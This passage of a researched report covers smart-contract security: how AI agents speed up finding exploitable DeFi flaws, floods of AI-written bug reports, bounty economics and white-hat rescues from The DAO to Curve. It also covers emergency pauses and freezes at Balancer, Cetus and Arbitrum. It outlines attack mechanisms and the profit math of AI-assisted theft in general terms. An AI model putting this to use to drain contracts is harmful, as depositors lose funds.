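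Gervais and Zhou also write that half of the flaws stayed open for more than 24 days, which is probably a slip for 24 hours. After a one-day delay, o3-pro's success rate is 27.0%, almost exactly half of the 54.2% it would achieve with unlimited time, so thieves must have exploited about half of the flaws within a day. But the sample includes only robbed contracts, and flaws that nobody has found yet have been open for longer, in some cases for years.

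Delay also affects profit. To stop a few rich contracts from dominating the result, Gervais and Zhou count at most $20,000 per exploit. If one contract in a thousand is flawed, an o3-pro search that starts a week late brings in at most

0.001 × 0.21 × 20,000 = $4.20

per contract, while the average AI cost plus their $3 for infrastructure comes to $6.59. Their text says that o3-pro stays profitable at this rate even with a 30-day delay, but the caption to their chart gives a rate of 0.6%, which fits the formula better. The $4.20 also assumes that the finder keeps everything. A white hat on a 10% bounty would get 42 cents.

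### Floods of AI-written reports

None of these calculations includes the time that the people who run a bounty program spend reading reports. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the main developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's submissions to curl's bounty program were worthless AI-written text and only about 5% described real flaws (Stenberg, 2025). The program had paid over $90,000 for 81 real flaws since 2019, and Stenberg had considered it a success. He closed it at the end of January 2026, as he explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026).

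Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate that a popular open-source project used to get two or three vulnerability reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. The sender may have spent a few cents on each report, but checking one can take a volunteer two to eight hours. If 5% are valid, developers would have to spend 40 to 160 hours checking 20 reports to find one real flaw.

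Large companies have had the same problem. Google's open-source bounty program stopped accepting reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google said the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027.

Good reports can overwhelm a program too. HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty program in spring 2026 because AI was finding flaws faster than developers could sort and fix them, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). HackerOne's chief executive said in Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* that the company was also receiving more AI-assisted reports of high quality.

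Most programs have stayed open but raised their requirements. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced stricter quality and novelty standards for Firefox reports. GitHub tells researchers to have a working demonstration before they submit, and has changed how it rewards low-risk findings. Among platforms for cryptocurrency projects, Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a first payment, Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam, and Code4rena restricts people with poor records.

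These rules may help thieves because, as Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) point out in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, they raise costs for researchers but not for thieves. In their model, expert researchers and thieves race to find the same flaws, and researchers join only if they expect to earn more than the rules cost them. Stricter rules therefore leave the company with fewer reports to read, but thieves face less competition and win more often.

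In the model's main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports cost nothing, this would raise the company's expected costs by 9%. With these figures, the rules save money only if reading reports previously made up more than about 13% of the company's costs from serious flaws. That threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from a theft, so a DeFi lender with large deposits should be more cautious about such rules than a project like curl. But the model ties the number of reports to how hard experts search, so it cannot represent a rule that deters careless senders without affecting experts.

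Requiring a working demonstration may come close to that in DeFi. A project can check a submitted attack within minutes, as in a replay test. An agent like A1 produces a working attack anyway, so the rule adds almost no work for its user, while someone who pastes in a chatbot's guess cannot comply. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) predicts that bounty programs in general will move this way, paying less for suspicions and more for confirmed findings that come with a fix. Since an immutable contract cannot be fixed, the most useful addition to a report would be a plan for getting the money out.

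Some evidence suggests that projects can attract better reports by paying more. Google raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024, before AI tools were common among bounty hunters. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the months before and after. The number of valid flaws rose by 37%, which could have been chance, but the evidence of an increase in the most valuable ones was firmer. Some of these came from experienced participants who turned to harder targets, and others from a few very productive newcomers. This supports Gervais and Zhou's call for larger bounties, although nobody seems to have run a similar comparison on DeFi programs.

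### Paying thieves to return the money

Projects that lose money to a thief often offer the thief a "bounty" to return it. In early December 2026 an attacker took about $2.23 million from Hydration, a DeFi network, by forging a price so that a little collateral appeared worth billions of dollars. Hydration paused its network and offered the attacker 10% to return the assets, according to White in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*. The team behind ApeChain, which lost almost $10 million at about the same time, also offered 10%. Wormhole had offered $10 million, or about 3%, to the thief who took $323 million in 2022, according to The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout*.

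Offering to let a thief keep 10% of the stolen money in exchange for returning the rest costs the owners little, because they had probably lost all of it. The offer also works when the contract cannot be changed, since the thief only has to send a payment. But a thief who expects to launder more than 10% has no financial reason to accept unless the deal also removes a real risk of arrest, and a project cannot promise that prosecutors will not pursue the thief.

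The larger harm is to the bounties that projects offer beforehand, because finders have a reason to steal first if projects routinely offer more after a theft than before one. If someone finds a flaw that endangers $2.23 million in a project whose bounties stop at $50,000, reporting it earns $50,000. Taking the money and then accepting a 10% offer earns $223,000, and the finder can negotiate while holding the funds. The self-described white hats who drained Liquid still held about 15% of the bitcoin after returning the rest.

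A project could remove that incentive by paying at least as much for a private report as it would offer a thief. For Hydration's loss, that would have been a bounty of about $223,000, roughly eleven times the median for a critical flaw. Under Immunefi's original 10% proposal, without the caps that many projects added, the bounty would have been the same.

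## Rescues carried out by exploiting the flaw first

A bug report obtained through a bounty may be of little use to owners who cannot patch or pause their contract. A public warning would alert thieves as well as depositors, so a white hat may use the flaw to take the assets first, often without the owners' agreement, and then return them.

Participants have described five such emergencies in some detail. In two, a white hat found the flaw before any thief had used it. In the other three, the rescue began only after a theft.

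### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by smart contracts. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to finance. When the token sale closed in May 2016, the fund held roughly 12 million ether, worth about $150 million, or 14% of all ether in existence, according to *Revisiting "The DAO"*, a reconstruction by the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. An investor who disliked the majority's decisions could leave by "splitting", which moved their share into a new fund with the same code, called a child DAO.

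The contract paid a departing investor before it reduced the investor's balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares this to a cash machine that hands over the money before updating the account, so that a quick customer can withdraw the same money repeatedly. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021), a video history, reports that a computer scientist at Cornell noticed the problem on 13 June. Slock.it, the company that had written the code, replied that the funds were safe and corrected the order of two lines in its next version, but the version that held the money remained unchanged.

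On 17 June a thief began splitting from the fund and, in about six hours, moved 3.6 million ether, then worth an estimated $53 million to $60 million, into a child DAO. The attack then stopped for unknown reasons, with about 70% of the fund untouched.

The thief could not spend the money yet, because every child DAO had a waiting period. On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016) estimated the wait at about 27 days in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. He also advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in most contracts until they had more experience with such errors.

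A few developers calling themselves the Robin Hood group decided to take the remaining 70% by the same method. They had no time for the week of debate required to propose their own split, so they planned to join one that was about to close. With half an hour left, Alex Van de Sande, an Ethereum Foundation designer in Rio de Janeiro, lost his internet connection and missed the deadline. He tried to reassemble the group the next day, but the others were busy.

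The rescuers got another chance on 21 June, when new attackers started draining the fund. They joined a split whose organizer they had identified, and large investors donated six million tokens to help. Having more tokens let the rescuers take more in each withdrawal, so they could drain the fund faster than the attackers. Junion says they secured 7.2 million ether, and BitMEX says 8.1 million. The higher figure fits the size of the fund better, since adding the thief's 3.6 million gives nearly the whole amount.

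The rescued ether was still at risk because it was now in child DAOs with the same flaw. The thief and the rescuers could follow each other into their new DAOs, and either side could have automated this and kept it up indefinitely.

Ethereum's developers first proposed a soft fork, a rule under which miners would refuse any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its children. This would have frozen the stolen ether without moving it. On 28 June, two days before the fork was due to take effect, Hacking Distributed (2016), a blog by academic researchers, described a flaw in it that would have let attackers clog the network, and the developers dropped the plan.

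That left a hard fork. Jeffrey Wilcke, a leading Ethereum developer, wrote that the Ethereum Foundation could not make this choice for everyone and that "no decision is the right one" (Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*). Supporters argued that taking the ether was theft even if the code allowed it, and that the fund was too large a part of Ethereum to lose. Opponents held that "code is law", that the attacker had used the contract as written, and that a ledger offers little security if people alter it when they dislike an outcome. In a vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% favored the fork.

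The fork took effect on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that about 12 million ether had moved to a refund contract and that roughly 85% of miners were following the new version. Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, explains that the fork left Ethereum's rules unchanged and made a single "irregular state change", transferring the balances of listed accounts to the refund contract. The thief's transactions are still on the ledger, so the fork did not rewrite history, as people often say it did.

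The fork took place 33 days after the theft. By Junion's count, the thief needed 41 days to get the money out, because a further two-week vote followed the 27-day wait. A later article on Hacking Distributed gives the delay as 34 days. The developers therefore had between one and eight days to spare.

By November 2017, investors had collected 97% of the ether. But the theft had not been reversed on Ethereum Classic, the version of the ledger that the dissenters kept, and the thief's 3.6 million coins there were by then worth about $67 million, more than the original haul.

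The rescuers also ended up with about eight million Ethereum Classic coins that belonged to investors. A successor team, the White Hat Group, took charge of them in August 2016. The next day, working with the Swiss exchange Bity, it tried to convert about three million into other currencies without announcing it. Exchanges froze most of the coins, and two days later the group said it would return them in their original form. Investors then had to claim their coins by a deadline, which the organizers extended twice. The investors had not chosen these custodians and had no say in what they did, though none of this shows bad faith.

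### The Parity wallets in July 2017

A year later, several of the same people were at a workshop at Cornell when someone phoned to say that a thief was emptying "the foundation's wallet", according to Vice's *How Coders Hacked Back to ‘Rescue’ $208 Million in Ethereum*, which is based on interviews with them. The Ethereum Foundation's money turned out to be safe, but an error in Parity's multi-signature wallets let anyone become a wallet's owner, and a thief had used it to empty three wallets belonging to start-ups. The thief took 153,037 ether, worth a little over $30 million. About $6.1 million of that came from one wallet and cost the thief 60 cents in fees, according to Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* (2017).

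The developers learned of the first withdrawal eight hours after it happened. About 500 other wallets had the same flaw, and some held more than a million dollars.

Volunteers in a chat group compiled lists of the vulnerable wallets and their balances. Only three people, the core of the White Hat Group, drained the wallets. Two of them, Jordi Baylina and Griff Green, happened to be in the same office in Barcelona that day. They moved the funds into an account they controlled, and that night Baylina announced what they had done and proved that the account was his.

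The rescuers had taken 377,105 ether and a large quantity of other tokens. Hacking Distributed valued the total at about $150 million on 22 July, and Vice valued it at $208 million two days later. Most of the difference comes from the tokens, whose prices were volatile and often based on few trades.

The owners found out about the rescue afterwards. One of the largest, the company behind the web browser currency Basic Attention Token, had nearly $50 million in the vulnerable wallets. In *Parity Multisig Wallet Attack and BAT* (2017), the company reported that somebody had moved its tokens "without our knowledge" to an address that "allegedly" belonged to white hats. Four days later, in *BAT Update to Parity Multisig Wallet Attack* (2017), it announced a full recovery and thanked the white hats for their "flawless execution".

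Returning money safely to 500 owners took more care than seizing it. *WHGBalanceVerification* (2017), published by Green and Baylina's start-up, Giveth, sets out the plan. The group would create a new wallet for each old one, with the same owners and settings but without the flaw. Before sending anything, it published a list of what each owner was owed and asked outsiders to recompute it from the ledger. Several did, and their results closely matched the group's. The check was worthwhile because two of the vulnerable wallets listed another vulnerable wallet as an owner and needed separate treatment.

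The stolen 153,037 ether could not be recovered. The 2016 fork had depended on a waiting period that kept the thief from moving the money, but the Parity thief could sell the ether immediately and had already begun to.

### Lien Finance and MISO

On 15 September 2020, a security researcher known as samczsun was looking through new contracts when he found one that held 25,000 ether, worth $9.6 million. Anyone could create the contract's tokens for nothing and exchange them for all of the ether. The contract belonged to Lien Finance, whose developers were anonymous. The project's only chat channel was public, and he could not tell whether the people running it were the developers (samczsun, *Escaping the Dark Forest*).

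He and Alex Wade, of the auditing company ConsenSys Diligence, considered exploiting the flaw themselves, but a bot might copy the exploit. They also considered asking Lien to tell its users to withdraw, but a thief might read the warning. Scott Bigelow, one of the people they called, had taken part in the failed recovery a few weeks earlier, when a bot took the $12,000.

The rescuers spent most of the night finding people and confirming their identities. Lien had hired two auditors, so the rescuers tried to reach its developers through them. The American staff at CertiK, one of the auditors, were asleep, so a colleague of the rescuers posted a casual message in Chinese chat groups, and someone put her in touch with the company's technical chief. The rescuers let one CertiK engineer join their call after checking his identity by official email. With his help, they reached Lien's developers,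 explained the flaw and got permission to proceed.

They also needed a miner. After they asked SparkPool's co-founder for help, his engineers finished an untested feature for private transactions in about two hours.

The rescuers split the job so that they never held the ether. Their four private transactions created the tokens and sent them to Lien, whose developers then exchanged them for the ether. This obscured the method and kept Bigelow from receiving $9.6 million that might have counted as his income. It also made the last step safer, because a bot that copied Lien's withdrawal would not have had the tokens to exchange. The private transactions waited about 15 blocks for SparkPool to mine a block. The operation took seven hours and saved all the ether.

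In 2021 samczsun found a flaw in MISO, a service of the exchange SushiSwap that lets projects sell new tokens by auction. According to his account, *Two Rights Might Make A Wrong*, he opened the contract at 9:44 in the morning, and by 10:13 he had tested an attack that let a bidder have the same payment counted several times. He then realized that the contract refunded any bid above the auction's limit, so an attacker could collect refunds on money never paid. The auction held 109,000 ether, about $350 million.

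By late morning samczsun was on a call with SushiSwap's developers and two people from Immunefi. They could keep quiet and hope no one else noticed the flaw, use it to take the money themselves in a private transaction, or buy up what remained of the auction and end it early, which needed an administrator's permission. They chose to end the auction, which would leave no pool of bids to steal. The team selling the tokens closed it by hand at 2:44 p.m., five hours after samczsun first looked at the code.

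The MISO rescuers ended the auction with an ordinary function that also moved the money out of danger. They didn't exploit anything, though the case is often listed among white-hat rescues. Because a second auction with the same flaw had no upper limit, it could not be ended this way, but it also paid no refunds that a thief could collect. An immutable contract may therefore have a function, built for another purpose, that can move money to safety, and finding it may be as valuable as finding the flaw.

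### Curve

The failure in July 2023 began in the compiler for Vyper, a smart contract language. The compiler translates source code into the form a blockchain runs, and three versions released in 2021 mishandled a lock meant to prevent the kind of repeated withdrawal used to take funds from The DAO. Someone reading the source code of an affected contract would have seen the lock, but it did not work in the compiled contract.

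Vyper's developers had corrected the compiler by the end of November 2021, about four months after introducing the error. In their review of the incident, they admit they did not realize what the error meant for contracts already in use and did not notify the projects concerned. A corrected compiler protects only contracts compiled with it. Several trading pools on the exchange Curve had gone live with code compiled by the old versions, and nobody could change that code.

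Robert Chen of the security firm OtterSec took part in the response (Chen, in *Vyper hack timeline*). Early in the afternoon of 30 July (UTC), an attacker took $11 million from the first pool. White hats noticed a sudden fall in a token's price, gathered in a private chat and worked out that the compiler was at fault. They deleted their public messages about it and were relieved to see others blame a more familiar kind of error. They took two hours and four minutes to get from first suspicion to a list of vulnerable variants, and by then attackers had drained two more pools.

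The biggest pool still at risk traded Curve's own token against ether. The white hats began writing an exploit to rescue it, but too many groups were investigating and rumors were spreading, so at about four o'clock they published the affected compiler versions. A first exploit was ready by six, and after seven another researcher shared a second one. Five minutes later, someone else emptied the pool. The white hats then devised a way to recover about 3,100 ether of what remained. Ten minutes after they had a working version, before they could use it, the pool was empty again. That money was later returned.

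Chen thinks the public announcement made a material difference, and that "half an hour more could have saved $18M". He may be right, but the thief's method differed from both white-hat exploits, so the thief probably worked independently, perhaps starting before the announcement. The announcement may also have helped some depositors withdraw in time, though nobody has counted them.

The white hats' planned rescue of the large pool recovered nothing, but most of the stolen money was returned by other means. Cryptonewz's *Curve Recoups 73% of Hacked Funds, Bolstering CRV Sentiment* (2023) quotes the security company PeckShield's figures for 7 August: about $73.5 million stolen, $52.3 million returned and $19.7 million still missing. The returned and missing amounts fall about $1.5 million short of the stolen total, so at least one figure is wrong. According to CoinDesk (2023), both white hats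 and attackers returned funds.

### What the successes had in common

| Case | At risk | Saved by rescuers | Lost | Time | Whose help the rescuers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | About 12 million ether | 7.2 to 8.1 million ether | 3.6 million ether, until the fork | 4 days to the rescue, 33 to the fork | Token donors, then most miners |
| Parity, July 2017 | 530,000 ether plus tokens | $150 million to $208 million | Just over $30 million | 8 hours before anyone noticed, then hours | Volunteers to list the wallets |
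| Lien Finance, 2020 | $9.6 million | All | Nothing | 7 hours | Owners, two auditors, one mining pool |
| MISO, 2021 | $350 million | All | Nothing | 5 hours | SushiSwap and the team selling tokens |
| Curve, 2023 | At least $73.5 million | Nothing by the planned rescue | About $20 million after returns | About 6 hours before the largest theft | Several independent groups |

In the two complete successes, Lien and MISO, few people knew about the flaw, the finder could identify the owners and get their agreement, and nobody else noticed for several hours. The Lien rescue also depended on private access to a miner. At Curve, knowledge of the flaw spread, and thieves were already stealing funds.

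The DAO and Parity rescues had few of these advantages. The flaws were visible to anyone who examined the thefts, and most Parity owners learned about the rescue from the news. Around 70% of the ether survived in both cases because the thieves left it there. The Parity thief had a working attack on more than 500 wallets and used it on three. It would be unsafe to count on this again, because an attack that works on one wallet can be run on 500 identical ones with a short program, as the Parity rescuers showed that evening.

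Five famous cases also give too favorable a picture of how rescues usually go. Samczsun remarks that nobody outside the group knew that day what had almost happened at MISO, and the incident is public partly because he wrote about it. People who try and fail have good reason to keep quiet, because they have attempted something that looks like a crime and may have shown the thief how to do it. A failed rescue appears on the ledger as an ordinary theft or doesn't appear at all. The $12,000 failure of 2020 is well known only because the people involved published an account of their mistake.

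### An emergency line and consent in advance

Rescuers from 2016 to 2021 relied on whoever was awake and knew the right people. A white hat interviewed by ChainCatcher said the hardest part was finding the real developers, because information about the flaw could leak before it reached them and thieves might take the money ten minutes later. The same person lets others send the rescue transactions, partly because of the responsibility.

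Samczsun later founded the Security Alliance (SEAL), the nonprofit that Xiao and colleagues turned to when they could not reach a developer in 2025. Its emergency line, SEAL 911, connects people who suspect an attack with experienced volunteers. Rescuers can therefore improvise less than they did in the Lien rescue, when it took several people and two languages to find a trustworthy contact at one company.

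Funding for this work has been uncertain. In late 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, SEAL and two other groups began paying stipends to people doing security work for the public benefit, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026). In August 2025 SEAL 911 was still looking for a lasting source of funds, according to CryptoSlate. A researcher at the trading firm Wintermute pointed to ether that The DAO's investors had never collected. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* reports that in January 2026 the custodians turned more than 75,000 of these ether, worth over $220 million, into an endowment for Ethereum security. They expect to earn about $8 million a year by depositing most of it with validators. Rapid-response teams are eligible for grants, so ether left over from The DAO, the first major rescue, may fund later ones.

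A project that adopts SEAL's Safe Harbor agreement consents in advance to white hats taking its assets through a flaw during an attack, provided they deliver the assets to an address the project has chosen. The project also sets the reward in advance, which removes the chance to bargain over it while holding other people's money, as the group that drained Liquid did in 2026. Rescuers could also act without first finding someone with the authority to approve the rescue.

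The agreement is meant for attacks already under way, so it would have suited Curve better than Lien or MISO, where no attack had begun. Somebody also has to adopt it, which is a more serious limitation for unpatchable code. If a contract's authors have disappeared, nobody can consent, yet these contracts are the most likely to have no protection except a rescue.

A project's promise also does not prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges. Marcus Christian, a lawyer specializing in cybersecurity, told Vice in 2017 that he would advise against such rescues under US law. He said "It's going to be a crime under the law" and that the only question was whether anyone would prosecute. He suggested involving law enforcement first. Van de Sande responded by comparing a rescue to breaking into a burning building to save a cat, and doubted that anyone would press charges for trespassing.

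Both have a point. The owners in the Parity case were grateful, so they were unlikely to file a complaint. But they were grateful after getting their money back, and a rescuer who loses the assets to a bot or sends them to the wrong address would face the same law with angry owners. Advance consent from the project probably strengthens the rescuer's position, but it is less clear that a project can consent on behalf of the thousands of depositors who own the assets.

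In 2017, the White Hat Group worried more about robbers than about legal risk, Green said. They kept their office address private and had a baseball bat at hand, and Baylina was not sleeping at home.

### More rescuers, less time

AI will probably enable more people to carry out rescues. At Curve, experts working under pressure took about two hours to write a working exploit. Agents like those in the replay tests have since reproduced past thefts in an hour or less. The AI agents in the October 2025 scan found the flaw, and an anonymous white hat, acting separately, rescued the money. It is not known whether that person also used AI.

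Finding the flaw was a small part of the work in the best-documented rescue, at MISO. The search and first test by samczsun took 31 of the 302 minutes. Writing a rescue contract took roughly another 130, although the team then closed the auction by hand. If AI had done both tasks instantly, about 140 minutes of calls, explanations and decisions would have remained. A thief can skip those steps, so an agent that finds and exploits flaws quickly can cut a theft to minutes, while a rescue that needs the owners' agreement still takes hours.

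Those hours used to be fairly safe. If strangers find a given flaw at a rate of 5% a year, the chance that one turns up during a seven-hour rescue is about 1 in 25,000. The rescuers at Lien were right to worry about leaks and bots, but a thief who independently found the same flaw that night would have been a remarkable coincidence. Suppose instead that half of all flaws attract a second finder within a day, which is about how fast thieves used the flaws in Gervais and Zhou's sample. The chance of a rival during the rescue becomes

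1 − 0.5^(7/24) = 18%

and cutting the rescue to two hours reduces it to about 6%. The sample contains only contracts that thieves did rob, so this exaggerates the danger for a typical flaw. It may be realistic when many people run a new model on the same contracts in the week it comes out.

More rescuers could also interfere with each other. Chen names the number of groups working in parallel as a reason the secret leaked at Curve. White hats who don't know about each other may also bid against each other for a place in the block, at the owners' expense.

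AI also does not supply the trust that a rescuer needs. Van de Sande said the White Hat Group acted in 2017 because people trusted it and it had the courage. Such a reputation takes years to build. The seven people who oversee the new DAO fund include Van de Sande, Green, Baylina, Buterin and Taylor Monahan, who helped organize the Parity rescue. A stranger with a capable AI agent can drain a contract just as well as they can, but the owners of the money would have no reason to believe they would get it back.

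Even a fully successful rescue leaves the vulnerable code running. On 24 July 2026, nearly six years after samczsun and the others saved Lien Finance's ether, a thief exploited Lien's contracts to take about $542,000 from a trader's account that had given them standing permission to spend from it. In *LIEN FINANCE HACK ANALYSIS*, the security company Verichains traces the theft to a different error in the same part of Lien's software, combined with a pricing contract that never checked whether the tokens it valued were backed by anything.

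## Emergency controls: pauses, upgrades and reversals

Anyone who still controls a flawed contract's code may be able to stop or replace it instead of rescuing the money. Many projects keep such powers for emergencies, and the operators of some blockchains can freeze or move funds. These powers ought to reduce losses from flawed code, but few people have tried to measure whether they do.

### How many contracts anyone can change

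Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, examined over 44 million Ethereum contracts and classified 3% as upgradeable. Developers had upgraded only 0.34% of those, or about 4,500 contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) reports a higher rate, with 583 of 32,186 proxies (1.81%) ever having switched to new code. Both counts are far below the 83,085 upgraded contracts in *The Dark Side of Upgrades*, so the number found depends heavily on how researchers look for upgrades.

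These percentages are a poor guide to where the money is. Qasse and colleagues found that about 90% of the contracts whose activity they checked had only one transaction, usually their own creation. Contracts that hold serious money are probably upgradeable more often. In Huang and colleagues' collection of past thefts, 28% of the robbed contracts used an upgradeable proxy. Thieves probably choose contracts with money in them, and the developers of those contracts use proxies more often, so this figure doesn't mean that upgradeability attracts thieves. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of the money in DeFi an upgrade or a pause could protect.

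### How fast teams respond

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 losses from 2016 to 2026. They judged that an emergency power could in theory have helped in 601 of them, and found that somebody used such a power in 130 cases.

Those 130 cases make up 22% of the 601 but account for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion lost, or 78%. The average loss was about $58 million with intervention and $4.4 million without it. This 13-fold difference presumably arises because large projects are more likely to have emergency powers, and because people use them, and write about using them, when a lot of money is at stake. Comparing losses with and without intervention therefore can't show whether intervention works.

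Elem and Talmon also studied 52 well-documented interventions in detail.

| Who decided | Cases | Typical time to act | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| An appointed committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A vote or a community-wide agreement | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Success here appears to mean the share of the endangered money that the intervention saved. Voting, the slowest method, has the highest success rate only because votes usually come after someone else has already frozen the money. The five cases in the last row include the hard fork after The DAO, which counts as 100%.

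Intervention also achieves little more often than the averages suggest. When the people in charge stopped a whole project or network, the average success was 40.4% but the median was only 10.0%, because a few interventions saved nearly everything. The times are optimistic too, because Elem and Talmon measure them from the first credible alert. After thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in 2022, nobody noticed for six days.

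### The Balancer theft

Balancer is an exchange run by smart contracts. Users deposit tokens in pools, and traders swap one token for another against those deposits. On 3 November 2025 attackers began draining pools that had a rounding error that slightly favored traders. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the error was normally negligible, but attackers could magnify it by first shrinking a pool's balances. The developers had noticed the rounding and commented in the code that they expected its impact to be minimal.

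Versions 5 and 6 of the pools had the same flaw. Balancer had traditionally allowed a trusted group to pause pools only during the six months after the release of their "factory", the contract that creates them. Nobody could ever pause a pool created after that window closed. The version 5 factory dates from July 2023, and its window closed in early 2024.

That spring, *Payload PR*, a proposal to Balancer's voters, introduced version 6 with a four-year window. Its supporters cited a flaw revealed in August 2023 that affected more than 100 pools, according to Blockworks' *‘Critical vulnerability’ reported in Balancer v2 pools*. Balancer protected about 80% of those pools and told users of the rest to withdraw. Most did, but an attacker took about $900,000 the following week, according to Blockworks' *Balancer pools exploited after last week’s vulnerability reveal*. The proposal's supporters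 argued that a pause could have prevented all of the losses. They also planned to stop the creation of new version 5 pools but left the existing ones open.

The November 2025 attacks on Balancer began at 7:45 UTC. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the monitoring company Hypernative triggered emergency controls within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every version 6 pool Balancer could pause had stopped a minute later. The pause blocked trades but still allowed withdrawals, so large depositors took their money out. SecurityWeek reported that the attacks mainly affected the version 5 pools, which nobody could pause.

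The pause came long before anyone understood the flaw. Certora did not identify the rounding error until 10:30 UTC, almost three hours after the attacks began. Defenders can pause a system as soon as they suspect a problem, without the diagnosis they would need for a patch or a rescue. This is a considerable advantage against attackers who can use AI to find flaws that defenders have never seen.

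The two versions are the closest thing to a natural experiment on pausing, since the same attackers used the same flaw on the same day. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the attackers may have started with version 5 for the larger sums it held. Pausing the version 5 pools at the same moment could also have saved only what they lost after the first 20 minutes or so, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

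Balancer's final report put the theft at $121.1 million, of which $45.7 million was "protected or recovered", according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. AMBCrypto subtracts one from the other and concludes that the attackers kept $75.4 million. But the $45.7 million includes $19.3 million in paused pools, which the attackers never took. Leaving that out gives

121.1 − (45.7 − 19.3) = $94.7 million

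which almost exactly matches the $94.8 million that Elem and Talmon cite from Balancer's report. Defenders recovered about 22% of the stolen money, instead of the 38% that AMBCrypto reported.

Much of the help came from outside Balancer.

| Who acted | What they did | Money saved or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Balancer and Hypernative | Paused version 6 pools | $19.3 million |
| StakeWise | Deleted its stolen tokens and reissued them | About $20 million |
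| Outside white hats | Took funds ahead of the attackers | $3.9 million |
| Balancer and Certora | Emptied older pools that nobody had attacked | $4.1 million |
| Gnosis Chain | Froze funds, then moved them by hard fork | $9.4 million |
| Berachain | Halted the whole network | About $12 million |
| Sonic | Froze the attackers' accounts | About a fifth of $3.4 million |

The largest recovery, about $20 million, relied on StakeWise's emergency power over its own tokens, which was separate from Balancer's code. The tokens represent deposited ether, and seven parties who jointly controlled an emergency key could delete them from anyone's wallet. They used the key about 90 minutes after the attack began. StakeWise then started a vote on giving up this power, which would also have let the key holders take tokens from any honest user.

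Berachain's validators halted their network two hours into the attack to protect an exchange that had copied Balancer's code. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* reports that about $12 million was intercepted there. Sonic's operators acted about as quickly, but they blocked only transfers sent from the attackers' accounts. The attackers had already authorized another account to move the tokens, and they got away with 78.5% of the money.

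The white hats worked under SEAL's Safe Harbor agreement, which Balancer had adopted before the attack. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, proposed paying them 10% of what they had saved once they proved their identities. Three rescuers on Arbitrum, who had saved only about $49,000 between them, gave up the reward rather than prove their identities. One forum member asked what message the identity checks sent to white hats whose help Balancer might need again.

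Users can be slow to withdraw their funds even after a famous theft. Judging by the block numbers in the proposal, the operation with Certora appears to have taken place about nine days after the first attack, when the older pools still held $4.1 million. Because the pools were so old, 0xDanko expected that many owners would never claim their share.

### Freezes by network operators

Gnosis Chain, Berachain and Sonic are small networks. Operators of larger ones have intervened too, and over larger sums.

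On 22 May 2025 a thief drained about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The thief moved about $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began refusing transactions from the thief's two accounts, as CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reported. The refusals froze the other $162 million. Cetus then asked for a change to Sui's software that would move the money without the thief's signature, and the Sui Foundation, which supports the network, organized a vote.

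Votes were weighted by the amount of Sui's currency staked with each validator, and 90.9% were in favor. The Defiant reported that the vote closed after two days instead of the planned week because support was so strong, and that less than 1% of validators voted against. The money went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the foundation and the security company OtterSec. The foundation abstained from the vote, although it was also lending Cetus money to cover the stolen money that the attacker had already moved out of reach.

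Validators froze the money before the vote on what to do with it, so people who object to validators refusing transactions had no say in the freeze. The vote could hardly have come first, because a thief with two days' notice would have moved the rest of the money.

After the KelpDAO theft in April 2026, about $71 million of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum. The network's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, took 30,766 ether from the thief's account, roughly a quarter of the $292 million stolen. Its notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes the method. In a single step, the council replaced a contract that links Arbitrum to Ethereum, moved the ether to an address where nobody could spend it, and restored the original contract. Only a decision by Arbitrum's wider governance could release the funds. (The notice dates this to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21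 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared almost 23 hours before that, so the council probably acted on the 20th.)

The council said it acted with information from law enforcement about the thief's identity. NewsBTC considered the method more important than the amount, because a governance body had overridden the normal finality of funds on the chain. The same method could presumably move anyone's ether on Arbitrum. Users rely on the council's judgment and on its members keeping their keys safe.

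The victims got more help from donors than from the freeze. By 30 April, a relief fund called DeFi United had secured over $300 million, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*. That was more than the thief had taken, and raising it required no power over anyone's account, but a small project could not count on similar donations.

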